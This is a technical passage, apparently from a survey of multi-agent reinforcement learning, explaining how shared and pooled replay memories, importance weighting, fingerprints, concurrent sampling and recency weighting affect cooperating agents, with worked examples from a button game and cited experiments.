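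The ensemble members all faced the same game, so every borrowed transition was valid for every member, whereas a teammate's transition may also come from a situation with different partners, as in the button game. In the share-all experiments, eight pursuers did slightly worse than without sharing and eight prey did better, but neither result separates the effect of having a smaller share of the learner's own data from the other effects of pooling. A cleaner test would keep the team, task and minibatch size fixed and vary only the fraction of each minibatch that comes from the learner's own experience.

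### Mixing in fresh data

Some methods guarantee each agent a supply of its own recent data. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) did this in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*. Their agents learned the same tasks at the same time in separate copies of the environment, each with different training settings, such as its learning rate.

LASER builds on V-trace, which clips importance weights, usually at 1. Clipping reduces the variance of the estimates but biases them. Suppose agent 1 moves left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, while agent 2 does the reverse. Agent 1's weights for agent 2's data are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a left move and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for a right move. After clipping reduces the 9 to 1, agent 2's left moves count for 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and its right moves for 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.1. The weighted data then match a policy that moves left half the time, which neither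 agent follows. Collecting more of agent 2's data doesn't remove this bias.

Schmitt and colleagues proved that mixing in enough data from the agent's current policy can prevent this distortion from changing which action looks best. In their tests on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, agents trained only on replayed data did much worse than agents trained on minibatches with one-eighth fresh data. Training was also stable when a quarter or half of the data were fresh, but agents learned most efficiently from their experience with one-eighth.

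When ten agents put their experience into a common memory, they did worse than agents without any replay, even though an eighth of each minibatch was fresh. Schmitt and colleagues solved this with a filter that compares the learner's policy in each state with the policy implied by the clipped weights, and rejects the data if the two are too far apart. In the example above, it would compare 90% left with 50% left.

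With the filter, sharing helped. After 50 million steps per agent on 57 Atari games, the best of nine agents had a median score of 370% of the human level with a shared memory and 233% without one. Some of this gain must come from the amount of data, since each sharing agent could learn from all nine agents' play. Still, the result shows that a low share of its own data need not harm an agent that keeps some fresh data and discards what it can't use.

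### How many samples is borrowed data worth?

For methods that use importance weights, a standard formula puts a number on the loss. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an estimate about as precise. If w₁ to wₙ are the weights of n samples, it is

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}
$$

In the earlier example, 90 of agent 2's 100 entries from cell 4 had a weight of 0.67 for agent 1, and the other 10 had a weight of 4. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the effective sample size is 100²/200 = 50. Agent 1 learns about as much from 100 of agent 2's entries as it would from 50 of its own. In SEAC's warehouse task, most weights were between 0.5 and 1.5. If all of them are in that range, 100 borrowed transitions have an effective sample size of at least 75.

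When cooperating policies drift apart, the samples they share can become almost useless for learning. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six policies that learned to control simulated robots in 24,576 parallel environments. One policy, the leader, learned from its own data and from that of the other five. With an existing method, SAPG, the effective sample size was only 2% of the actual number in one task and 11% in another. Penalising policies for straying too far from the leader raised these figures to between 72% and 94%.

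Their full method also rewards the followers for behaving differently from one another. It scored higher than SAPG on four of six manipulation tasks and about the same on the other two. These robots, like the ensemble members, were not working together. The result suggests that similar policies make sharing more efficient, although teammates that need to specialise may lose some of that efficiency.

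Q-learning doesn't use these weights, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A low effective sample size can still be a useful warning that two agents choose very different actions, which is what hurt the passive learners.

### When some agents fill the memory

An agent's own data makes up 1/N of its samples only if all N agents contribute equally. Suppose two robots work in a dangerous area, and in a typical episode robot 1 breaks down after 20 steps while robot 2 lasts for 180. If both sample uniformly from a pooled memory, only 10% of robot 1's samples are its own, compared with 90% of robot 2's, even though robot 1 has more need to learn from its mistakes.

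The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of samples from each agent, as Shared Experience Q-Learning does, so each of the two robots supplies half. But the algorithm then draws each of robot 1's transitions nine times as often as each of robot 2's, so the network may overfit to robot 1's few episodes.

Another option is to draw uniformly and multiply each update by a weight, here 5 for robot 1's transitions and 0.56 for robot 2's. The updates are the same on average but noisier. By the formula above, a minibatch of 32 would be equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted samples, so drawing equally from both robots is usually better when the designer controls the sampling.

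Shared data can also be skewed toward larger teams. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained one policy for teams of one to eight drones that collect readings from sensors on the ground. Every drone adds its own experience at every step, so a team of eight produces eight times as much data per step as a lone drone. If all team sizes were equally common and all episodes equally long, lone drones would supply about 3% of the data and teams of eight about 22%.

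Lamenza and colleagues trained small teams more often, choosing a team of N agents with probability proportional to 1/N. If episodes were equally long, each of the eight team sizes would then supply 12.5% of the data. They measured the actual shares at three points in training, and each time these were closer to 12.5% than when team sizes were chosen uniformly. Late in training, however, teams of one and two supplied more than 12.5% and teams of five to eight supplied less, perhaps because larger teams had learned to finish sooner. A correction worked out in advance can therefore become inaccurate as the agents improve.

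The policy trained this way had a higher success rate than one trained with uniform team sizes, by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for lone drones. A third policy, which used uniform team sizes but drew its training samples evenly across those sizes, also improved on the uniform policy overall, but by less.

This is fairly direct evidence that skew does harm, because the group with the least data gained the most. But each policy came from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The skew was also between team sizes, which may not have the same effects as skew within one team.

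A designer doesn't always know which data are under-represented. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) tests a method that favours unusual samples without using rewards or labels. It gives each sample a *leverage score*, which measures how far its features are from those of the other samples. In a single-agent test with a robot arm, the method raised the success rate on a rare task from 0.49 to 0.69. A method given information about which samples were rare reached 0.74.

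The improvement came from scoring short sequences relative to the goal. Scoring single transitions helped little, because a rare behaviour can pass through ordinary positions. The same approach might help a team in which one agent has an uncommon job, but the experiment had only one agent.

### When noisy errors fill the minibatch

Prioritised replay can produce lopsided minibatches even when agents contribute equally to the shared memory. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each supply half of the memory, but a faulty sensor adds random noise to agent 2's rewards. After some training, agent 1's TD errors are around 0.1 and agent 2's are around 0.4. With the exponent α = 0.6, the algorithm draws agent 2's transitions about 2.3 times as often, so they make up 70% of the samples. Further training doesn't change this much, because the noise keeps agent 2's TD errors high even when its value estimates are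 correct.

The correction used in prioritised replay addresses this by multiplying each update by 1/(N·P(i)), where N is the number of transitions in the memory and P(i) is the probability of sampling transition i. Raising this factor to a power β between 0 and 1 makes the correction partial. With β = 1, agent 2's updates get a weight of 0.72 and agent 1's get 1.65, so each agent again accounts for half of the total weight. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* includes annealing among the standard tools for this correction. Annealing typically starts with a partial correction and strengthens it during training, so the agent benefits from uneven sampling early and the distortion is reduced later.

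This correction restores the proportions in the memory, but those may be uneven too. If robot 1 supplies 10% of the transitions, it counts for 10% after a full correction. When both the memory and the priorities favor some agents, a team could choose the agent evenly and then choose among that agent's transitions by priority. Each agent would then supply an equal share of the samples on average, but the experiments with SUPER and Shared Experience Q-Learning didn't test this method.

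Priorities can also make several learners draw the same samples. Huang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams*, simulated drones that inspect chemical leaks and intercept wildfires. Flying is dangerous, so only a few drones in each cluster gather experience, which they put in a shared memory. Many learners draw minibatches from it independently, and the cluster combines their updates.

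If eight learners draw 32 transitions each, they make 256 draws, but these might include only 100 different transitions. Huang and colleagues measured the ratio of different transitions to draws. Increasing the minibatch from 8 to 256 lowered the ratio by more than 60% on average, and increasing the number of learners from 8 to 64 lowered it less. The additional learners used more energy without reliably improving the results.

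Prioritised replay still outperformed uniform replay in these tasks, improving success by 8–15% for the chemical leaks and making it two to five times as high for the wildfires. Success seemed to depend on whether the transitions with large errors were also useful, as judged afterwards from the researchers' knowledge of the task. The rank correlation between this measure and the final success rate was 0.37 for the leaks and 0.70 for the fires. Large errors can come from noise or from failures from which agents learn little, so prioritising by error works best when the transitions with large errors are also useful.

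### When teammates record the same event

Random sampling from a memory breaks up consecutive steps, but it doesn't remove the correlation between teammates' experiences at the same time. When the corridor's door opens by luck, both robots record a reward of 1, and both transitions push the estimates upwards even though they come from the same lucky event.

A standard result from statistics shows how much this costs. Suppose a minibatch contains n samples in groups of m, and each group comes from a single moment. Let every sample have variance σ², and let any two samples in the same group have a correlation of r. Different groups are independent. The variance of the minibatch average is then

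$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big]
$$

For independent samples it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is therefore

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}
$$

If a minibatch of 256 samples comes in groups of 8 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it is worth 256/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 57, independent samples. If teammates' samples were perfectly correlated, it would be worth 32, one for each moment. The formula is sound, but the 0.5 is only illustrative, since the actual correlation depends on the task. The argument for its effect on real teams rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

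How the algorithm draws samples also matters. A joint memory keeps simultaneous experiences together, so drawing 32 moments from a team of eight gives 32 groups of eight, as in the example. SEAC's updates are grouped similarly. With four agents and four copies of the environment, the 80 transitions in an update come from only 20 separate moments, and the five steps from each copy are consecutive.

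A large pooled memory mostly avoids the problem of correlated samples from teammates. If eight agents fill a memory of 120,000 transitions and the algorithm draws 256 of them uniformly, each sample has only about a 1.5% chance of coming from the same moment as another. The effective sample size is then close to 256, even if teammates' transitions are highly correlated.

Some methods deliberately have teammates with separate memories draw the same moments, as described earlier. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017) gives a reason for this. If the agents draw independently, one may learn its half of one plan while the other learns its half of a different plan. In the corridor, robot A might train mostly on episodes in which it went left and B went right, while B trains on episodes with the roles reversed. Both would then learn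 to go left. Drawing the same moments makes it more likely that they settle on the same plan. It doesn't reduce the effective sample size of either agent's minibatch, since each network trains only on its own agent's sample from each moment.

### How much time a pooled memory covers

If each of K agents adds one transition per step, a shared buffer of N transitions covers N/K time steps.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case, in which 900 agents play a repeated game with their neighbours on a grid and pool their experience in a memory of 90,000 transitions. They fill it in 100 steps, whereas a lone agent would need 90,000. The memory therefore never covers much more than a thousandth of the 95,000 training steps.

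When the replay memory covers only a short time span, two of the main reasons for using replay are weakened. The first is reuse. If 100 steps fill a memory of 90,000 transitions and the network trains on one minibatch of 256 per step, it makes 25,600 draws before the memory's contents are replaced. Each transition is drawn about 0.28 times on average, and roughly three quarters are never drawn. The second is variety. The agents' policies and overall pattern of behaviour may barely change within 100 steps, so all 90,000 transitions can reflect nearly the same situation. The memory then can't smooth out the swings that Mnih and colleagues worried about.

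Drawing from so few moments also brings back the correlation between teammates. Each sample in this minibatch shares its moment with about 2.6 others on average. If the correlation between any two agents were 0.5, the 256 samples would be equivalent to about 113 independent ones. But each agent plays only its four nearest neighbours, so most pairs probably interact little at any given moment. With an average correlation of 0.01, the minibatch would be equivalent to about 250 independent samples. In this case the short time span is probably the greater problem.

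Enlarging the memory in proportion to the team would restore its time span, but this takes more storage, and a longer span isn't always better. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that QMIX learned more stably with a memory of 5,000 episodes than with one of 20,000. One explanation it gives is that samples go out of date more quickly in multi-agent tasks than in single-agent ones.

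## Why does stored experience go out of date when teammates are still learning?

An agent's stored experience records how the task responded to its teammates' behaviour at the time, so it becomes misleading as they learn and behave differently. Some early work with deep networks stopped using replay for this reason. Later methods keep the memory and correct for its age, make teammates replay the same moments, or favour recent data. Outdated experience is still often better than none. In the best-known test, a set of StarCraft battles, agents with an uncorrected replay memory did better than agents without replay.

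### The environment as one agent sees it

The rules of a task give the probability P(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) of each next state s′, where a_i is agent i's action and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. Agent i controls only its own action, so the transition probabilities it experiences are an average over what its teammates do:

$$
P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})
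$$

The factor π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that the teammates choose those actions, which is the product of their individual probabilities. The agent's effective reward is averaged over the teammates' actions in the same way. P stays fixed throughout training, but π₋ᵢ changes whenever a teammate learns, which causes the non-stationarity.

Suppose agent 1 is waiting on its button in cell 1 of the corridor and agent 2 is in cell 4. Early in training, agent 2 always turns back from cell 4, so agent 1 stores the transition (1, stay, 0, 1). Later, agent 2 learns to move right from cell 4, and the same wait opens the door and earns a reward of 1. The old transition accurately records what happened, but waiting no longer leads to that result. Each time agent 1 replays it, its estimate of the value of waiting falls.

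Teammates usually change by degrees, and then the proportions in the memory become wrong. In the earlier button game, pressing costs 0.4 and pays 1 if both agents press. Suppose agent 2 used to press 20% of the time and now presses 80% of the time, and agent 1's memory contains 1,000 of its own presses, mostly from the earlier period:

| Agent 1's presses | Number | Number that paid | Average payment | After the cost of 0.4 |
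|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent 2 changed | 800 | 160 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| After agent 2 changed | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Whole memory | 1,000 | 320 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

Pressing is now worth 0.40, but training on the whole memory teaches agent 1 not to press, and agent 2 would then probably stop too. Old data can therefore end cooperation just as it becomes worthwhile.

### Training without replay

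At first, researchers avoided the problem. In 2016, Foerster and colleagues disabled replay in their work on agents that learn to communicate. According to Amato, they had found that performance was worse with replay. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues kept only recent experience in memory when they studied agents in social dilemmas.

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Foerster and others, argues that both workarounds waste data and can make training unstable. Most Q-learners act at random with some probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. In the paper's experiments, as ε falls, an agent without replay trains almost entirely on the actions it currently estimates to be best. When it then explores, it reaches states whose values it has not updated for a long time, and the errors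 in those values spread into its other estimates.

### Weighting samples by what teammates would do now

The first remedy in that paper is importance weighting, applied to the teammates' actions. A one-step Q-learner needs no weight for its own action, but the probabilities of its teammates' actions have changed since the agent stored the sample. The training system therefore records the probability of the teammates' actions along with each transition. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the squared TD error by

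$$
w=\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}
$$

In the button game, an old press that was rewarded gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because agent 2 is now four times as likely to press. An old press that failed gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 160 old successes then count as 640, and the 640 old failures count as 160. The 200 recent presses, 160 of them successes, keep a weight of 1. The average reward is therefore (640 + 160)/1,000 = 0.80, which is correct.

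The correction is exact only if every agent sees the full state. When agents see only part of it, their choices depend on what they have observed so far, which in turn depends on everyone's past policies. Foerster and colleagues could not calculate the terms this adds to the correction, so they treat the weight as an approximation.

The weights also vary so widely that the 1,000 presses above are equivalent to only about 357 equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size. This problem gets worse as agents explore less. Suppose ε is 0.02 and a teammate has changed its favourite action since the sample was stored. The teammate would now repeat its old action at most about 2% of the time, so the sample's weight is about 0.02 and the agent learns almost nothing from it. In the experiments, most weights ended up no larger than about ε, and the agents learned mostly from a few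 samples.

To limit this variation, Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2. In the button game, clipping would reduce the weight of the old successes from 4 to 2 and the estimated payment from 0.80 to about 0.71. With n agents, they also raised each weight to the power 1/(n − 1), because multiplying many probabilities gives extreme results. If four teammates are each half as likely to repeat their actions, the product is 0.0625, but its fourth root is 0.5. They also divided the weights by their running average to keep the overall learning rate steady.

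### Telling the network when a sample dates from

The second remedy still counts old samples fully but gives the network a way to distinguish them from new ones. If an agent's network took its teammates' policies as an input, its values would stop drifting, because the value of pressing doesn't change for a given partner policy. But those policies are themselves neural networks, with far too many weights to use as an input.

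Foerster and colleagues noticed that an agent only needs to handle the versions of its teammates that appear in its memory. These versions follow a single path through training, so a sample's position on that path is enough to identify them. The researchers therefore add a *fingerprint* to each observation, made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate.

In the button game, the network could learn that pressing is worth −0.20 when the fingerprint is from early training and +0.40 when it is from late training. When agent 1 acts, it uses the current fingerprint and presses. The network can still learn things that have not changed from the old samples, such as the penalty for pressing.

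Late in training, once the policies settle, the fingerprint's iteration number keeps rising while the values stay the same, so the network has to learn that many different inputs mean the same thing. The fingerprint also tracks how far training has progressed but does not describe what the teammates do. It would probably be a poor guide if a new partner joined partway through, because the partner's skill would not match the training stage it records.

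### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in battles between teams of three marines and between teams of five. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the area around it, while the game controlled the enemy. The team earned a reward for damaging the enemy and another at the end for its remaining health, so rewards were much more frequent than in the StarCraft task used to test SEAC. The exploration rate fell from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. After each episode, the agents trained on episodes drawn at random from memory, ten for the smaller battle and six for the larger.

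The researchers used two kinds of network. A *feed-forward* network uses only the current observation, while a *recurrent* network also carries information forward from earlier ones. For each kind, the researchers compared five versions: no replay, ordinary replay, replay with importance weights, replay with fingerprints, and replay with both.

Ordinary replay outperformed no replay in every case. With feed-forward networks, the weights helped slightly and the fingerprint helped much more. With recurrent networks, neither remedy helped in the smaller battle, but the fingerprint clearly improved results in the larger one. Using both remedies was no better than using the fingerprint alone.

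The recurrent networks benefited less because they could already infer roughly when in training a sample was collected. An episode full of seemingly random moves by teammates, for example, is probably from early training. Foerster and colleagues checked this by fitting a simple linear model to predict the exploration rate from a network's internal memory halfway through an episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even for networks trained without fingerprints, and more accurate for those trained with them.

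These experiments cover two battles in one game, and the results appear as learning curves, with no table of final scores. But the fingerprint is still a standard remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends storing the training iteration, the exploration rate or a policy version number with each transition.

### When teammates replay different moments

Even if all the stored data were up to date, agents with separate memories could still disrupt one another by training on different events. Suppose the two agents in the button game play the following four rounds:

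| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses | Presses | Both get 0.6 |
| 2 | Presses | Doesn't press | Agent 1 loses 0.4 |
| 3 | Doesn't press | Presses | Agent 2 loses 0.4 |
| 4 | Doesn't press | Doesn't press | Both get 0 |

If both agents replay round 1, both become more likely to press. If agent 1 replays round 1 while agent 2 replays round 3, agent 1 becomes more likely to press and agent 2 less likely. Agent 1's next presses then fail more often, and it may also stop pressing, even though both do best when they press together.

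*Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, the 2017 paper by Omidshafiei and colleagues, solves this with *concurrent sampling*, described earlier, in which all agents draw the same episodes and time steps. The agents agree on a random seed before training, so they don't have to communicate afterwards.

For example, both generators might pick episode 17, step 3, when the corridor's door opened. Agent 1 looks up (1, stay, 1, 1) and agent 2 looks up (4, right, 1, 5). Together, these make up the entry that a joint memory would have returned. Amato notes that the agents need memories of the same size for this to work. They must also delete old episodes in the same order and make the same number of draws, or their samples will stop matching.

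Concurrent sampling selects data the way a joint memory does, but each agent still trains only on its own half, so it can't calculate the single team error that methods such as VDN use. Concurrent sampling also doesn't remove misleading failures. If both agents replay round 2, agent 1 still learns that pressing lost it 0.4.

Omidshafiei and colleagues used recurrent networks, which train on several consecutive steps, so the agents also had to start each sequence at the same step. A sequence could start before the episode or run past its end, and training ignored the blank steps. This gave every step the same chance of being used. Otherwise the last steps would appear in fewer updates, which matters most when the only reward comes at the end.

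Some theory supports having agents learn from the same events. Amato explains that when agents use a simple policy-gradient method and each updates only its own policy, together they follow the gradient of the team's return. If they all update at the same time on the same data, they are guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a point that no small change improves.

### Discounting failures

The 2017 experiments combined concurrent sampling with *hysteretic* learning, an earlier method for handling failures a teammate may have caused. An agent uses its normal learning rate for positive TD errors and a smaller one for negative ones. If agent 2 presses 20% of the time, the true value of pressing for agent 1 is −0.20. If agent 1 learns from negative errors at a fifth of the normal rate, its estimate settles at about +0.16, so it keeps pressing while agent 2 learns. However, its estimates are too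 high, and if agent 2 never improved, agent 1 would go on losing 0.4 on most presses.

The agents had to capture moving targets on a grid and earned a reward only if they did so simultaneously. For two agents and one target on an 8 × 8 grid, the average return was 0.76 ± 0.11 with hysteresis and 0.05 ± 0.16 without it. When there were two targets and the agents failed to see them 30% of the time, agents without hysteresis became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and failed to learn on larger ones, while agents with hysteresis performed well at every grid size. These comparisons changed the learning rate but not the sampling, so they don't show how much concurrent sampling contributed.

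### Favouring recent experience

If old samples are the least reliable, an agent can simply replay them less often. Köpf, Tesfazgi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Control*, gave a transition stored at time c the following priority at time k:

$$
\tau_c(k)=e^{-|k-c|}+\xi
$$

The chance of drawing a transition is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. The constant ξ can give very old transitions some chance too. Calculating these chances for the whole memory at every step would be slow, and the agent might overfit to its latest experience, so Köpf and colleagues first drew up to 256 transitions uniformly, then chose 80 of those by priority. While the agents were still acting at random, the first draw was also 80, so recency had no effect. It grew to 256 as exploration declined, because a partner's latest behaviour is most useful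 to know once it is no longer mostly random.

With their settings, the exponential matters less than it seems. The memory held 100,000 transitions and ξ was 0. When 256 transitions are drawn uniformly from a full memory, transitions next to each other in age are about 390 steps apart, so each has almost no chance of being picked compared with the next newer one. If the algorithm never picks the same transition twice, it takes the newest 80 of the 256. That is close to sampling uniformly from the newest third of the memory, which could also be done by using a smaller memory.

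In the test, two agents pushed the same cart to balance a pole. One earned rewards for keeping the pole upright and the other for keeping the cart near the centre. The agents learned to do both when they used three new mechanisms, including recency weighting, but never learned to balance the pole without them. However, the paper doesn't test recency weighting separately from the other two.

One of the other two mechanisms also addresses outdated data. Because the agents knew the physics of the cart, they could recalculate a stored transition as if the partner had applied no force. These imagined transitions cannot go out of date because the partner's behaviour does not affect them. However, the agents could not learn to work with the partner from them, so they used them mainly early in training.

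### When age is a poor guide

Discarding old data helps only if those are the data that no longer apply. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point with single agents whose environment changes partway through training. It compares sampling from up to a million transitions with sampling only the newest 10,000, and measures how well a transition's age predicts whether it comes from the old environment. In a team, age could be a poor predictor of which data still apply if policies swing back and forth. If agent 2 alternates between the left and right ends of the corridor, agent 1's older experience may match agent 2's current behavior better than its recent experience does.

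The age of data can also be a poor guide to its usefulness when training goes wrong. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained cooperating language models on pairs of answers ranked by preference. In one domain, a method called MADPO collapsed midway through training, and older data worked better than newer data, the opposite of the trend elsewhere. The paper attributes this to the larger number of good examples in the data from before the collapse.

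The best balance of old and new data also depended on the learning method. A decay factor multiplied the weight of older data, so a low factor meant relying mostly on new data. MADPO, which trains the models directly on preferences, did best with factors between 0 and 0.2 in most tasks. A second method, which first trains a model to predict rewards, did best with factors above 0.5 in all four domains, perhaps because a reward model needs to see a wider range of answers.

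*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) takes a more direct approach, measuring how much the environment has changed and prioritising samples accordingly. The method improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods on four simulated robot tasks with changing conditions. These tasks also involved one agent at a time, but a teammate that is learning changes an agent's conditions too.

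### How long should the memory be?

A short memory reflects teammates' current behavior better, but it holds fewer samples, and those samples are more alike. *Policy as Data* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a single agent that learns from its own past policies. Shortening the window makes estimates less biased toward older policies but noisier.

The button game shows how the two errors combine. Suppose agent 2's chance of pressing is currently about 50% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per round. Agent 1 presses every round and estimates that chance from the last W rounds. The data are W/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate is too low by 0.00005 × W. The estimate's random error is √(0.25/W).

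| Rounds in memory | Error from old data | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 370 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.052 |

The best memory length here is about 370 rounds. It would fall to about 230 if agent 2 changed twice as fast, and rise to about 580 if neighbouring rounds were so similar that four gave only as much information as one independent round. Memory should therefore be shorter when teammates learn faster and longer when the data are correlated. A pooled memory covers less time, so correlated data become a problem sooner.

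Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how best to favour recent data, using simulated humanoid robots that each learned alone. They compared three sampling rules whose samples were equally recent on average but were spread over the memory to different degrees. They measured this spread as entropy, which the table converts into the number of transitions that would give the same spread if sampled uniformly. Efficiency means the area under the learning curve, compared with uniform sampling from a million transitions.

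| Sampling rule | Equivalent number of transitions | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Probability rises smoothly from the oldest transition to the newest | About 400,000 | +12.9% |
| Uniform over the newest 300,000 | 300,000 | +4.6% |
| ERE, an older rule that concentrates more sharply on recent data | About 200,000 | −41.4% |

Recent samples thus helped only when they were also varied. When the agent replayed many large minibatches per step, uniform sampling did about as well as favouring recent data, because the agent saw plenty of recent transitions anyway. Favouring recent data helped most when each transition was used only a few times. This is often true for teams that pool their data, but these experiments did not include teams.

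Older data is not always harmful, even when other agents are learning. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents against copies of themselves in small games with hidden information, such as liar's dice. It tested replay memories holding 1 to 64 times as much data as each fresh batch, and larger memories did not make the agents easier to beat. However, the replayed data trained only the critic, and the agents were opponents rather than teammates.

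Cooperating Q-learners still usually use moderately sized replay memories. The QMIX baseline in *MA-JEPA* (2026) stores 5,000 episodes, which was the more stable size in the earlier QMIX comparison, and doesn't use prioritised replay.

### Choosing which joint samples to replay

Prioritised replay is harder to apply in a team, because a large TD error has more than one possible cause. Kota, Fan and colleagues describe a "familiarity paradox" in *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's errors can stay high in states it visits often, because its teammates keep changing what happens there. A rule that picks large errors would then keep choosing these familiar states, where more practice may not help. Methods like SUPER have the same problem, because they use the error to decide what to share.

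If each agent followed its own priorities, the team would also lose the benefit of concurrent sampling, since agents with different errors would replay different moments. One solution is to give a single priority to the whole joint transition. Gogineni, Mei and colleagues, in *AccMER*, describe a rule of this kind from an earlier method called MAC-PO. The weight of a joint transition is proportional to three factors multiplied together:

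- the size of the team's TD error;
- a factor that is larger when the team's current estimate is closer to the best achievable value;
- a factor that depends on how likely each agent was to choose its action.

For two agents with action probabilities π₁ and π₂, the third factor is 1 + π₁ + π₂ − 2π₁π₂. It is 1.18 if both agents took actions they choose 90% of the time, or if both took actions they choose 10% of the time. If one took a 90% action and the other a 10% action, it rises to 1.82. The rule therefore favours moments when one agent took an unlikely action while its teammate took a likely one. This might help because the effect of a single agent's choice is clearest at those moments.

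Choosing samples can also take a lot of computing time. In a predator-prey task, updating the networks took about 35% of training time with three agents and 86% with 48, and drawing minibatches was the largest part of that. AccMER saves time by keeping the highest-priority transitions in the minibatch for many updates and replacing only the rest at each update. With 32 agents, it cut total training time by 25.4% compared with MAC-PO, without a notable loss of reward. With the memory and minibatch sizes listed in the paper, it would reuse the same top transitions for 390 updates, which could be risky if teammates were changing quickly.

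A different approach splits the team's reward so that each agent's part of a joint transition gets its own priority. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics-Assisted Experience Replay Strategy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose the individual rewards so that each agent's TD error equals the team's error multiplied by that agent's influence on the team's value:

$$
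\delta_i=\delta_{\text{team}}\cdot\frac{\partial V_{\text{team}}}{\partial V_i}
$$

If the team's error is 0.5 and two agents' influences are 0.8 and 0.2, multiplying them gives agent errors of 0.4 and 0.1. The priority of each sample then combines the size of the individual reward, the TD error, the change in the agent's value from one step to the next, and the randomness of the agent's policy. A search procedure adjusts the importance of each of these quantities during training.

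This method improved performance by up to 17.6% in StarCraft battles between teams of identical units and by 8% on average in a football simulation. The paper, a short summary of the work, doesn't separate the effect of the new priorities from that of the divided reward. None of the four quantities measures a sample's age, so a sample may still have a large error because a teammate has changed since it was recorded.

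## Can agents that share one network and one memory still cooperate?

Agents that share one network and one memory can cooperate well when they should all behave alike. When they need different roles, pooled training can make every role look equally good to every agent. Adding each agent's identity to the network's input solves this in principle, but in practice it is often only a partial fix. Two recent studies of teams with one network and one memory report that cooperation breaks down under certain conditions, but neither shows that sharing caused the breakdown.

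### Why teams share a network

Parameter sharing is common because it saves data and computation. Thirty robots with separate networks have thirty sets of weights to train, each from only one robot's experience. With a single network, every robot's experience trains the same weights.

Tan's hunters with a common policy were an early example, and researchers brought the idea into deep learning in 2016 and 2017. Foerster and colleagues used it in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where each agent received its own index number so that it could specialise. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on the experience of all agents and scaled it to 200 pursuers on a 128 × 128 grid. They also compared learning methods that each used one shared network. A policy-gradient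 method that used only fresh data beat a deep Q-network in a pursuit game and another replay-based method in a task where walking robots carry a package together. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the replayed samples had gone out of date as the agents learned, but they didn't test this.

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with and without parameter sharing. The shared networks received each agent's identity as an input. Sharing gave higher average returns in four of the five groups of tasks, all except simple games defined by a payoff table. The differences in average returns were within the noise, but several individual gains looked significant. In two of the groups, the gains were largest where rewards were rarest.

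The poor results of SNAC in the warehouse and of parameter sharing in Pursuit suggest that sharing a network can also hurt performance when agents need different roles.

### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents choose between task A and task B at the same moment, and each earns 1 only if they choose different tasks. Agent 1 has settled on A and agent 2 on B. Each explores by picking the other task 10% of the time. On average, 100 rounds produce the following data:

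| Data from | Task | Times chosen | Times paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
| Agent 1 | B | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 | A | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 | B | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
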